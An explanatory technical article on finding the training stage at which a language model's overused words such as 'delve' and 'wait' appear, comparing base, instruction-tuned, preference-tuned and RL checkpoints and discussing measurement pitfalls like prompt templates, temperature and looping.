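# Finding the training stage at which a language model picked up a word: comparing base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned checkpoints

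## Training stages, checkpoints and word patterns

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one in several stages, and the finished model often uses particular words and phrases far more than people do. "Delve" became the best-known example in English. Other examples are the sentence template "not X, but Y" and the "wait" that many models write when they interrupt a mathematics problem to check a step. If the developer kept a copy of the model from the end of each stage, researchers can have every copy write text, count the word, and see between which two copies the count went up.

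The word "delve" became nearly fifteen times as common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a public database of mostly biomedical literature. "Delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in 2020 and 8.50 times per million in 2024, with data up to early May. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two years, on 30 November 2022. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report that the early GPT models behind ChatGPT favoured "delve" over alternatives such as "explore" or "examine", and that the preference was much weaker in GPT-5.

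Abstracts alone cannot show that a model is responsible, so Juzek and Ward also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. The new abstracts heavily overused "delve" and related words. Juzek and Ward list several possible causes, including the text the model first trained on, the example conversations it trained on later, its design, and human evaluators' ratings of its answers. They could only test these indirectly for ChatGPT, because companies keep most details of training secret. Where a developer publishes a copy of the model from every stage, researchers can replace much of the guesswork by counting how often each copy uses the words.

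### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may take two or three. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens as a product of these single steps:

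$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities. Training means adjusting the weights.

An invented example shows how this bears on a word's frequency. After the words "In this paper we", a model might give "show" a probability of 20% and "delve" a probability of 0.5%. Sample that continuation 200 times and "delve" turns up about once. If further training lifts it to 5%, it turns up about ten times, and a reader starts to notice. For a word $w$ that is a single token, the expected count in a sampled text of $T$ tokens is the sum of its probabilities along the way, averaged over the texts the model might write:

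$$\mathbb{E}[\text{count of } w] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[P_\theta(w \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\big]$$

Training can raise a word's count by making the word more likely in the same context, or by making the model write more often in contexts where the word was already likely. For example, a model that starts writing out long solutions will produce more of the words common in long solutions, even if its probabilities at any given point in a solution have hardly changed.

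### What drives each stage

**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer feeds the model documents and adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the average of

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over the training documents. The signal is the text itself, and no one marks any of it as good or bad. A word that is common in a certain kind of document therefore becomes likely when the model continues a document of that kind. If "delve" is rare in the data, pretraining gives the model little reason to write it often.

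One example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its training in *Olmo 3* and release the data along with the models. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the kinds of sources other open models use, plus a large new collection of academic PDFs.

**Mid-training** keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller, selected data mixture, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining amount. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions with answers, as well as reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before its final answer. A phrase that is rare on the web but frequent in such traces can become likely at this stage, at least when the text looks like a worked problem. Olmo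 3 then had a shorter phase on long documents.

These steps produce the base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush's name and then a jumble of web-page fragments. Developers call the later stages post-training, and these turn the base model into an assistant.

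**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example answers and produces the instruction-tuned checkpoint. The loss is again next-token prediction, but the data is now only prompts with answers. Lambert describes it as a per-token update: each token of an example answer becomes a little more probable in similar contexts. Of the stages after the base model, SFT links data to vocabulary most directly. If "delve" is common in the example answers, the model will use it often too. Words absent from the answers become less probable, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one and the words that do appear gain probability.

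The source of the examples therefore matters. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million prompts with answers, and generated many of the reasoning traces with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models from other developers. Olmo 3 was thus trained to reproduce any verbal habits of those two models that filtering didn't remove.

**Preference tuning** uses prompts with two answers each, one marked as better, to make the model favour the better kind. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that, unlike SFT, preference tuning applies the training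 signal to a whole response and includes negative examples, which are answers the model should become less likely to give. He also regards this stage as largely a matter of style, so it is an obvious one to check when a model starts overusing a word or phrase.

Preference tuning gives a word a net push upward if it is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. If it is equally common in both, the upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel. A word can get a net push upward even if nobody liked it, because evaluators may have preferred longer or better-organised answers that tended to contain it. The preference pairs can also be built without human evaluators. Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs for their reasoning model by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, so differences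 in vocabulary between the stronger and weaker models were part of the training signal.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. This requires no example answers. In RLHF the scores come from the reward model, so preference tuning and RL are one stage. Many recent recipes separate them and use RL mainly for tasks where a program can check the result. In Olmo 3's mathematics training, the checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward comes from test cases, and for some other tasks it comes from another language model acting as judge.

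Ettinger and colleagues turn rewards into updates by comparing each answer with its group. For answer $y_i$ out of $G$ answers to prompt $x$, the advantage is

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(x, y_1), \dots, r(x, y_G)\big)$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The reward depends only on the final result, but every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update therefore pushes up the probability of a word that is more frequent in correct answers than in wrong ones, whether or not the word helped solve the problem. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

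RL trains on the model's own samples, so it can't directly reinforce a word that never appears in them. SFT can still train the model to use such a word, because its examples can contain any text.

Developers can reorder or skip these stages. In **zero-RL**, the developer applies RL to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. Olmo 3 includes such a branch, called RL-Zero. The branch is useful for tracing words because it rules out example answers and preference pairs as sources of any word the model picked up after the base stage.

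### Checkpoints at the end of a stage and within a run

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Loading it restores the model as it was then, and the model can be used to generate text. Developers save checkpoints so that they do not lose weeks of computing if training crashes, and some publish them.

Published checkpoints usually come from the end of a training stage. The post-training recipe *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) comes with four for each model size: the base model (Meta's Llama 3.1), the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final model after RL with checkable rewards. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the difference between two consecutive checkpoints comes from a single stage. Comparing them doesn't separate the effects of that stage's data, algorithm and settings.

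Other checkpoints are saved partway through a stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained a small model from the OLMo 2 family, the predecessor of Olmo 3, starting each stage from the endpoint of the one before. It lists copies saved every 1,000 updates during mid-training and SFT, every 500 during DPO, and every 200 steps during RL. An update, or step, is one adjustment of the weights.

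Checkpoints from within one RL run show how a word's frequency changed between the start and the end. The prompts and the reward usually stay the same throughout, so the counts form a curve. The word may jump in the first few hundred steps, climb slowly to the end, or rise and fall back. A word that became ten times as frequent halfway through a run and then returned to its old level would seem unaffected by RL if only the endpoints were compared. The endpoint can also be somewhat arbitrary, and a word's final rate depends on when training stopped. Ettinger and colleagues first released their larger reasoning model after 750 steps of RL, later continued the same run to 2,300, and stopped there because they had run out of computing capacity, although scores were still improving.

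### What counts as a pattern

Individual words are the simplest patterns to trace, but a pattern here means any feature of text that one can define in advance and recognise in the same way in every checkpoint's output.

For a word, the definition must specify which forms count. The figures for "delve" above cover only that exact form. "Delves" went from 0.21 to 14.38 per million in the same abstracts, so a count of "delve" alone misses the more frequent form. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies where reasoning models got the word "wait". It matches every spelling variant, with or without a capital and whatever punctuation follows, and reports occurrences per 1,000 tokens.

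A phrase template, such as "not X, but Y", has fixed parts and open slots, and its instances may share no words beyond the fixed ones. A recurring motif is looser. It is a piece of content that recurs in varying words, such as the same name for the heroine of every story or a closing paragraph that always offers further help. Motifs are harder to define than words, and two people may disagree about whether something is an instance. But once there is a workable rule for recognising a motif, checkpoints can be compared in the same way as for words.

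### Three questions about a pattern

Kou and colleagues treat text sampled from a model's successive checkpoints as a historical corpus, and date patterns in it much as a linguist dates a word from the documents it appears in. Applying the approach to any pattern involves answering three questions.

- Where did the pattern appear? One looks for the earliest checkpoint that produces it at more than a negligible rate.
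- Where did it grow? The stage with the largest increase may come later, as when a word enters at a low rate with the example answers of SFT and multiplies under preference tuning.
- What caused it? The answer would name particular documents, example answers, preference pairs or rewards.

An answer to either of the first two questions is a stage-level attribution, a claim that a pattern appeared or grew during a particular training stage. Finding the cause is much harder than finding the stage, because a stage may contain millions of examples and the counts do not show which of them produced the pattern.

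## Choosing checkpoints that can be compared

Researchers can estimate how much a training stage changed a word's rate by subtracting the rate in an earlier checkpoint from the rate in a later one. This works only if the developer trained the later checkpoint from the earlier one. With Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it is easy to compare the wrong pair. Its four published checkpoints are a base model, an SFT model trained from that base, an RL model trained from the SFT model, and an RL-Zero model trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. Subtracting the SFT model's rate from the RL-Zero model's rate would not measure the effect of a training stage, because neither model was trained from the other.

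Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in all four checkpoints and found 4.95 per 1,000 tokens for the base, 6.62 for RL-Zero, 3.77 for SFT and 6.65 for RL. RL-Zero and SFT both start from the base, and RL starts from SFT. SFT therefore lowered the rate from 4.95 to 3.77, not from 6.62 as the listed order might suggest. RL raised it from 4.95 to 6.62 when applied to the base, and from 3.77 to 6.65 when applied to the SFT model.

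### Parents, children and the stage between them

A checkpoint's parent is the model whose weights its training started from. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) traces the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" through open models by comparing checkpoints with their documented parents.

A checkpoint's name doesn't reliably show which weights its training started from. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints of several model families in training order. For Olmo 3 7B (7 billion weights), the order is base, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and Instruct. The names and order would be the same if the developers had started Instruct-SFT from the SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model. In that case, the step from base to Instruct-SFT would include training on millions of reasoning traces, and a word learned from those traces would seem to come from ordinary chat answers.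 Researchers need to check the starting weights of each stage in the release paper or the training configuration.

*Answering in the User's Variety* also records an exact snapshot identifier for every downloaded model. This is worth copying because a developer can replace a model's files without changing its name.

Ideally, a parent and child checkpoint differ by one training stage. Even then, the comparison measures only that stage's effect on that parent. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same kind of RL for 1,000 steps from both their SFT checkpoint and their DPO checkpoint. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, RL lowered the SFT checkpoint's score by 3.1 points and raised the DPO checkpoint's by 1.6. GPQA scores are noisy and these came from single evaluation runs, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Still, a word that becomes more common under RL in one release may not do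 so in another.

A stage also includes the developer's choice of which result to keep. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. They compared the candidates on benchmarks and with informal "vibe-test" questions, and published a weighted average of two of them as the SFT checkpoint. Another candidate trained on the same examples might have used a given word somewhat more or less.

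Counting requires only the checkpoints, but finding the examples behind a count requires the training data. Olmo 3's developers published both the data pools, which are the full collections they gathered, and the data mixes, which are the tokens they trained on. The mid-training pool contains 4.77 billion tokens of reasoning traces from the model QwQ, of which 1.87 billion went into the mix. The mix is the better place to search for a phrase, because the developers left much of the pool out of training.

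### What the staged releases contain

The table lists the main releases. An arrow means that the checkpoint on the right comes later in the training order.

| Release | Published checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B, 13B, 32B) | base → SFT → DPO → Instruct | Published |
| Olmo 3 base (7B, 32B) | pretraining → mid-training → long-document training, which yields the base model | Published for each stage |
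| Olmo 3 Think (7B, 32B) and 3.1 Think (32B) | base → SFT → DPO → RL | Published for each stage |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (7B) and 3.1 Instruct (32B) | SFT → DPO → RL | Published for each stage |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B) | base → RL, with separate runs for mathematics, code and other tasks | Published |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 base → SFT → DPO → RL | Post-training data published; Llama's pretraining data not |
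| MiMo-7B | base → SFT → RL, and base → RL-Zero | Base mixture includes reasoning data |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | base → final model, after SFT and DPO | Base mixture includes reasoning data |
| Qwen3 (8B, 14B) | base → final model, after SFT and RL | Pretraining data not published |
| Llama 3.1 | base → Instruct | Pretraining data not published |

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are the best models for tracing a word from its first appearance to its source. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the release paper for OLMo 2, announces that all training code, datasets, checkpoints and logs are public. Olmo 3 includes reasoning models (Think), RL-Zero models and Instruct models, which answer directly, so a researcher can compare three kinds of training that start from the same base model.

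Tülu 3 is just as good for the stages after the base model, but if its base model, Llama 3.1, already used a word, nobody outside Meta can search the training data for the source. Kou and colleagues report that the pretraining mixtures for MiMo and SmolLM3 include reasoning data. That could explain why both base models already write "wait", but it doesn't identify the documents responsible.

Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 have only a base checkpoint and a final post-trained checkpoint, with none published from the stages in between. Some models don't even have a published base checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Qwen3 32B.

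### "Instruct" often covers several stages

Developers usually use "Instruct" to name the finished assistant, not the checkpoint after SFT. In both Olmo generations, the Instruct model has gone through SFT, DPO and RL. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, has an extra RL checkpoint between DPO and Instruct.

Names without a stage label can also be misleading. In the older Tülu 2 family, "tulu-2-7b" is the model from which the DPO model was trained. In Tülu 3, the name without a stage label refers to the final model, after RL.

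Comparing a base model with an "Instruct" model therefore measures the combined effect of several stages, which may partly offset one another. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges chat answers, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scored 42.2 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 59.8 after RL. A reader with only the first and last scores would see a moderate improvement after SFT and miss that RL had undone over a third of the gain from DPO. A word's frequency can likewise rise during DPO and fall during RL.

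Kou and colleagues found no occurrences of "wait" in samples from Qwen3-8B's base model and 3.93 per 1,000 tokens in those from the final model. Qwen's developers applied both SFT and RL between these two checkpoints, so outsiders comparing them can tell that the model picked up the word in post-training, but not at which stage.

### "Base" models may have read assistant answers

A base model's writing can depart from ordinary human writing even before post-training. Older base models were roughly samples of human writing, but about 8.3% of Olmo 3's mid-training mix consists of reasoning traces and another 6.1% of instructions with answers. Together they come to more than 14 billion tokens, nearly all of it written or rewritten by machines. Some of the traces come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so wording typical of GPT-4.1 could enter Olmo 3 before anyone had trained it to be an assistant.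 The long-document phase that follows mid-training draws about two thirds of its tokens from the same mix.

The instruction data includes an expanded version of the examples used in Tülu 3's SFT. So the Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on answers that the Llama 3.1 base model is not trained on until Tülu 3's SFT. If the frequency of a word common in those answers rises during Tülu 3's SFT but stays level during Olmo 3's, this may be because Olmo 3 learned the word one stage earlier.

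A base model can be trained on assistant conversations without its output showing it. Ettinger and colleagues first marked the turns of each conversation with the special tokens that chat models use. The resulting models kept producing these tokens in their answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They then replaced the markers with blank lines between messages. The published base model was trained on many assistant answers as plain text, and its output shows no obvious trace of the chat format.

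Other developers have a good reason to do the same. In a test with the total number of tokens held constant, including the traces and instructions in an intermediate version of the mix raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

The remedy is to go back one more checkpoint. Olmo 3's developers published the model as it stood before mid-training, so Kou and colleagues could establish that it picked up "wait" during mid-training and not earlier. When the earliest checkpoint is MiMo's base model, we can say only that the word was there before post-training began.

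### Version numbers are not stages

Version numbers don't show how two models are related. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B are two points in a single RL run, so comparing them shows what the additional RL did. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. But OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 share no parent, because the developers pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch on new data. If a word is frequent in Olmo 3 and rare in OLMo 2, any stage of either model's training could have caused the difference.

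The same problem affects comparisons of commercial models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree." It scored each model, in bits, by how improbable its answers were among those of all the other models, so a model that gives common answers scores low. Each extra bit means that the answers are, on average, half as likely.

In OpenAI's line, the score falls from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released on the same day, scored 1.60, 1.94 and 1.99, a spread nearly half as large as the drop over the whole line. We therefore can't conclude from the drop alone that post-training gradually made the answers more conventional.

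Across 58 models from six developers, Parikh first found a weak tendency for later releases to give more conventional answers (correlation −0.27). The tendency disappeared once he accounted for tier, such as whether a model was the small, fast version or the large one. At least part of the apparent trend came from which model sizes happened to be in the sample at each date.

Yakura and colleagues report a weaker preference for "delve" in GPT-5, but this is also a difference between releases. OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the example answers, the reward, or all of these. The comparison therefore doesn't show which training stage produced the preference or weakened it.

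### What checkpoints within a stage add

Olmo 3's developers also published checkpoints from within the stages. In the RL-Zero run for mathematics, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" appeared 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens at the start, 17.0 times at step 1,900 and 12.4 times at the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss that peak.

Denser checkpoints also show whether a change was gradual. In the same run, the share of occurrences written as "Wait" followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. A steady drift over the whole run would produce the same two figures, but the intermediate checkpoints show a shift from one level to another between steps 1,000 and 1,900. This leaves a researcher much less of the training run to examine, though dating the shift more precisely would require measuring more checkpoints within that interval.

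All these points come from a single training run. Sampling more text from each checkpoint makes the curve more accurate for that run, but cannot show whether a second run with the same recipe would peak at the same step, or peak at all.

Averaging checkpoints can put false steps into such a curve. The Olmo 3 32B base model is the average of three checkpoints from the end of its long-document training, and its mid-training checkpoint is the average of two runs. A small jump between the last saved checkpoint and the published model may therefore come from averaging rather than further training. The 7B model's mid-training checkpoint is easier to interpret because it comes from a single run.

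The learning rate causes a similar difficulty. Ettinger and colleagues warn that it strongly influences how good a model looks in the middle of pretraining. To judge the 32B model during its run, they averaged four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart. The learning rate may also affect word counts, so it is safer to compare mid-run checkpoints with each other than with a stage's final model.

### Closed models

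Outsiders can use only the finished version of most commercial models. They can give successive releases the same prompts and record what changes, as Parikh did. They should keep the transcripts, because nobody outside the company can sample a model again once it is withdrawn. Parikh collected 78,708 of the 80,640 answers his design called for, and most of the missing ones were from models that his service no longer offered when he added more prompts.

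Outsiders can also look for the same habit in open models. Peng and colleagues found that five commercial models use the Mandarin "not X, but Y" pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. They then studied the effect of training stages in open-weight models, whose checkpoints anyone can download. If SFT raises the pattern there, it is a plausible cause in the commercial models too, but the evidence is only an analogy, because the companies may use different examples, rewards and order of stages.

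Only the developer can replace the analogy with a measurement, because it has the unpublished checkpoints, the example answers, the preference pairs and the reward model. It can also repeat a stage from the same parent checkpoint with one component removed, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they took the traces and instructions out of the mid-training mix. Outsiders can run small experiments of this kind on an open base model, but for a closed model they would need the company to run them or to publish the checkpoints.

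## Getting comparable text from each checkpoint

Base and tuned models respond differently to the same prompt because a base model only continues text. Given "Explain how vaccines work", a tuned model explains, while a base model may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Words that are common in explanations will then be more frequent in the tuned model's output, even if the base model would use them just as often when writing an explanation. Researchers can make the two tasks more similar in several ways, each of which affects the word counts.

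### Prompt formats and their costs

One option is to give every checkpoint the first half of a human document and count words in the continuation. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, did this with 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. They gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the same prompt, which was an instruction to continue the academic article followed by half an abstract. They cut off continuations at twice the length of the input and got 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the Instruct model, all on the same subjects and in the same genre. The real second halves of the abstracts show what people wrote at the same points.

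This task is natural for a base model but rather odd for an assistant. Some continuations contained remarks such as "Certainly, here is", so Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o remove commentary and repetitive loops. Because GPT-4o wrote out each cleaned abstract in full, it could have changed some of the wording. It would be safer to have the cleaning model mark where the commentary starts and let a simple program remove it. Continuations also don't show conversational habits, such as closing with an offer of further help.

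Researchers can instead phrase the request so that an answer is the natural continuation. A plain-text question-and-answer frame does this with one label before the question and another where the answer should begin. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The template ends where the assistant's thinking should start.

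Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested such templates by giving six base models 500 competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these base models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them behave much like SFT models.

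Adding a template lowered these Qwen models' scores. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four examples, then the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |

A poor template can make a later training stage seem to have a larger effect than it did. Liu and colleagues found that the 1.5B base model averaged 7.9% over five benchmarks with the R1 template and 33.1% with the bare question. After RL with a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% whichever template they had used. RL therefore seems to add about 32 points with the R1 template and 7 with the bare question, but much of the larger gain only recovers performance that the template had suppressed.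 Word counts could be distorted in the same way. If a template makes the base model use a word less, and RL then trains the model on that template, the habit of using that word may seem to appear during RL.

**Few-shot prompting** puts several answered examples before the question. A base model will usually continue the pattern and answer, but it may also copy the examples' wording. This may have happened in Kou and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3 RL-Zero. On GSM8K, the frequency of "wait" rose from 4.62 per 1,000 tokens in the base model to 17.10 after RL. On MMLU-Pro, where they used the benchmark's official five-example prompt, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.22.

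The examples may not be the whole explanation, because the two benchmarks also differ in subject. The MMLU-Pro sample covered physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. But neither the questions nor the examples prevent a model from writing "wait". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, wrote it 4.10 times per 1,000 tokens with the same MMLU-Pro prompt and 3.37 times on GSM8K.

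Applying the chat template to every checkpoint makes the inputs identical, but the base model may hardly have seen the template's special markers. Kou and colleagues instead sample from each series of checkpoints using the template from that series' own training. For OLMo 3 RL-Zero, the template is a plain English request, without chat markers, to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on the last line. The base model and the RL checkpoints all get this same request.

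This makes comparisons cleaner within a series but worse between series. Kou and colleagues sampled the RL-Zero series at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. For the Olmo 3 Think series, they used a chat template, temperature 0.6 and a limit of 12,288 tokens, and counted "wait" only in the model's reasoning before the answer. Subtracting the base model's rate in the first series from an SFT model's rate in the second would mix the effect of training with the effects of these differences.

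The last option is to **score fixed text** instead of sampling. The researcher runs the same passage through each checkpoint and records the probability of "delve" at chosen positions. This avoids differences caused by temperature, length limits and unanswered questions. But fixed-text scores miss any rise in the word's use that comes from the model writing more often in contexts that suit it, so they are best used alongside sampled text.

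### Part of the jump after SFT is learning to answer

Suppose a share $a$ of a checkpoint's tokens belongs to real answers, and the rest to stray continuations. The measured rate of a word is then

$$r = a \, r_{\text{answer}} + (1 - a) \, r_{\text{other}}$$

If 40% of a base model's text consists of answers, and the model uses "crucial" twice per 1,000 tokens in answers and never elsewhere, the word's measured rate is 0.8 per 1,000 tokens. If SFT then raises the share of answers to 100%, the measured rate rises to 2.0. The word looks two and a half times as common, even though the model uses it in answers exactly as often as before.

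Parikh had this problem when he tested open checkpoints with prompts that ask for a one-word answer. He sampled the base models as raw completions, so a base model could respond to "Name a tree" with something other than a tree. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the score for unusual answers fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, by far the largest drop of any stage. Parikh warns that part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer the prompt.

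To separate the two effects, he took about six common answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave them, using a question-and-answer frame for the base model and a chat turn for the tuned ones. The base model and the SFT checkpoint each ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. SFT raised that answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%, which is a real change but a much smaller one than the sampled answers suggest.

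For longer text, a researcher can classify the responses, as Liu and colleagues did, and count the word only in those that answer the question. The researcher should also report the share of responses that answer at each checkpoint, because the size of the problem depends on it.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature $T$, the probability of token $w$ becomes

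$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Lower temperatures make likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If there are only two possible next tokens, a word with a probability of 80% rises to 91% at $T = 0.6$, and a word with 5% falls to about 0.7%. A drop in temperature can therefore raise a word's count in one checkpoint and lower it in another.

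The final OLMo 3 RL-Zero checkpoint shows how much sampling temperature can matter. The rates of "wait" given earlier, 4.9 per 1,000 tokens for the base model and 12.4 after RL, come from samples at temperature 1.0. At 0.6, Kou and colleagues counted 5.1 and 76.5. With the same two sets of weights, RL appears to multiply the word's rate by 2.5 at temperature 1.0 and by 15 at 0.6, so neither factor describes the effect of RL unless the temperature is given with it.

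At a rate of 76.5, roughly every thirteenth token belongs to a "wait", which seems too frequent for ordinary reasoning. At temperature 0.6, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses hit the length limit, against 17.8% for the base model. Some of them may have been stuck repeating the word, but this is a guess, because Kou and colleagues don't give a separate rate for the finished responses at that temperature.

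Lowering the temperature can also shrink the measured difference between models. Parikh found that two releases built on the same DeepSeek V3 base model differed in score by 1.62 bits at temperature 1.0. The gap was 0.55 bits with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Of the 105 models he accessed through an online service, 47 showed no sign of applying a temperature setting of 0. Researchers can avoid this problem with open checkpoints by running the models themselves.

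Researchers should run all the checkpoints in the same way. The final checkpoint of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally with weights compressed to 8 bits, and 1.90 bits through the online service.

### Loops and the length limit

A looping model repeats the same passage until it reaches the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) appears at least 20 times. They sampled open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Each repeat also raises the probability the model assigns to the next one.

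Even one loop can greatly change a word's measured rate. For example, nine finished responses of 1,000 tokens each, with five instances of "wait" in each, would have a rate of 5 per 1,000 tokens. Adding a tenth response that gets stuck in a loop and runs to 8,000 tokens, with "wait" as every fourth token, would raise the overall rate to 120. A loop can also lower the rate. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, the model kept restating how to form a two-letter word, and a loop like that adds thousands of tokens without "wait".

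Training can change how often a model loops. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%. SFT on reasoning traces could therefore introduce loops as well as the traces' vocabulary.

Kou and colleagues show how the length limit affects a single checkpoint, a small Qwen model they had fine-tuned on solutions in which many sentences open with "Wait". They sampled 800 responses under each of three settings. YaRN is a technique that lets a model handle longer texts.

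| Length limit | Responses cut off | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, all responses | Finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 tokens | 46.8% | 7.55 | 7.07 |
| 8,192 tokens | 23.1% | 9.13 | 6.32 |
| 8,192 tokens with YaRN | 22.3% | 6.82 | 7.52 |

Every row uses the same weights, but the overall rate varies by about a third. The rate for finished responses varies less.

Counting only finished responses instead of all responses can reverse the direction of a change between checkpoints. DeepScaleR's developers trained it by RL from a small model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. During that training, the rate of "wait" fell from 5.04 to 4.15 per 1,000 tokens over all responses but rose from 3.65 to 4.07 among finished ones. In Qwen3.5-4B, post-training raised the rate on both counts, but by much more over all responses (from 1.15 to 3.82) than among finished ones (from 1.18 to 1.68).

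Dropping the unfinished responses only partly helps, because they tend to come from harder problems. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest. If a later checkpoint finishes more often, its finished responses will include harder problems than the earlier checkpoint's do. Researchers should report both rates and the share of responses cut off. They can also compare the checkpoints on only the problems that both finished.

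### Wording and subject matter

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect. When Parikh asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond", compared with 88% when he asked for a precious stone. A researcher who rewrites a prompt between two checkpoints, perhaps to make it clearer for the base model, could easily create a difference of that size.

The subject and difficulty of the problems also affect how often a word appears. The OLMo 3 base model used "wait" at similar rates on all the mathematics benchmarks that Kou and colleagues tried, between 4.62 and 5.49 per 1,000 tokens in finished responses. After RL-Zero training, the word was about one and a half times as frequent on the 2024 AIME problems and almost four times as frequent on the much easier GSM8K problems. A single figure for the increase would therefore depend heavily on the mix of problems.

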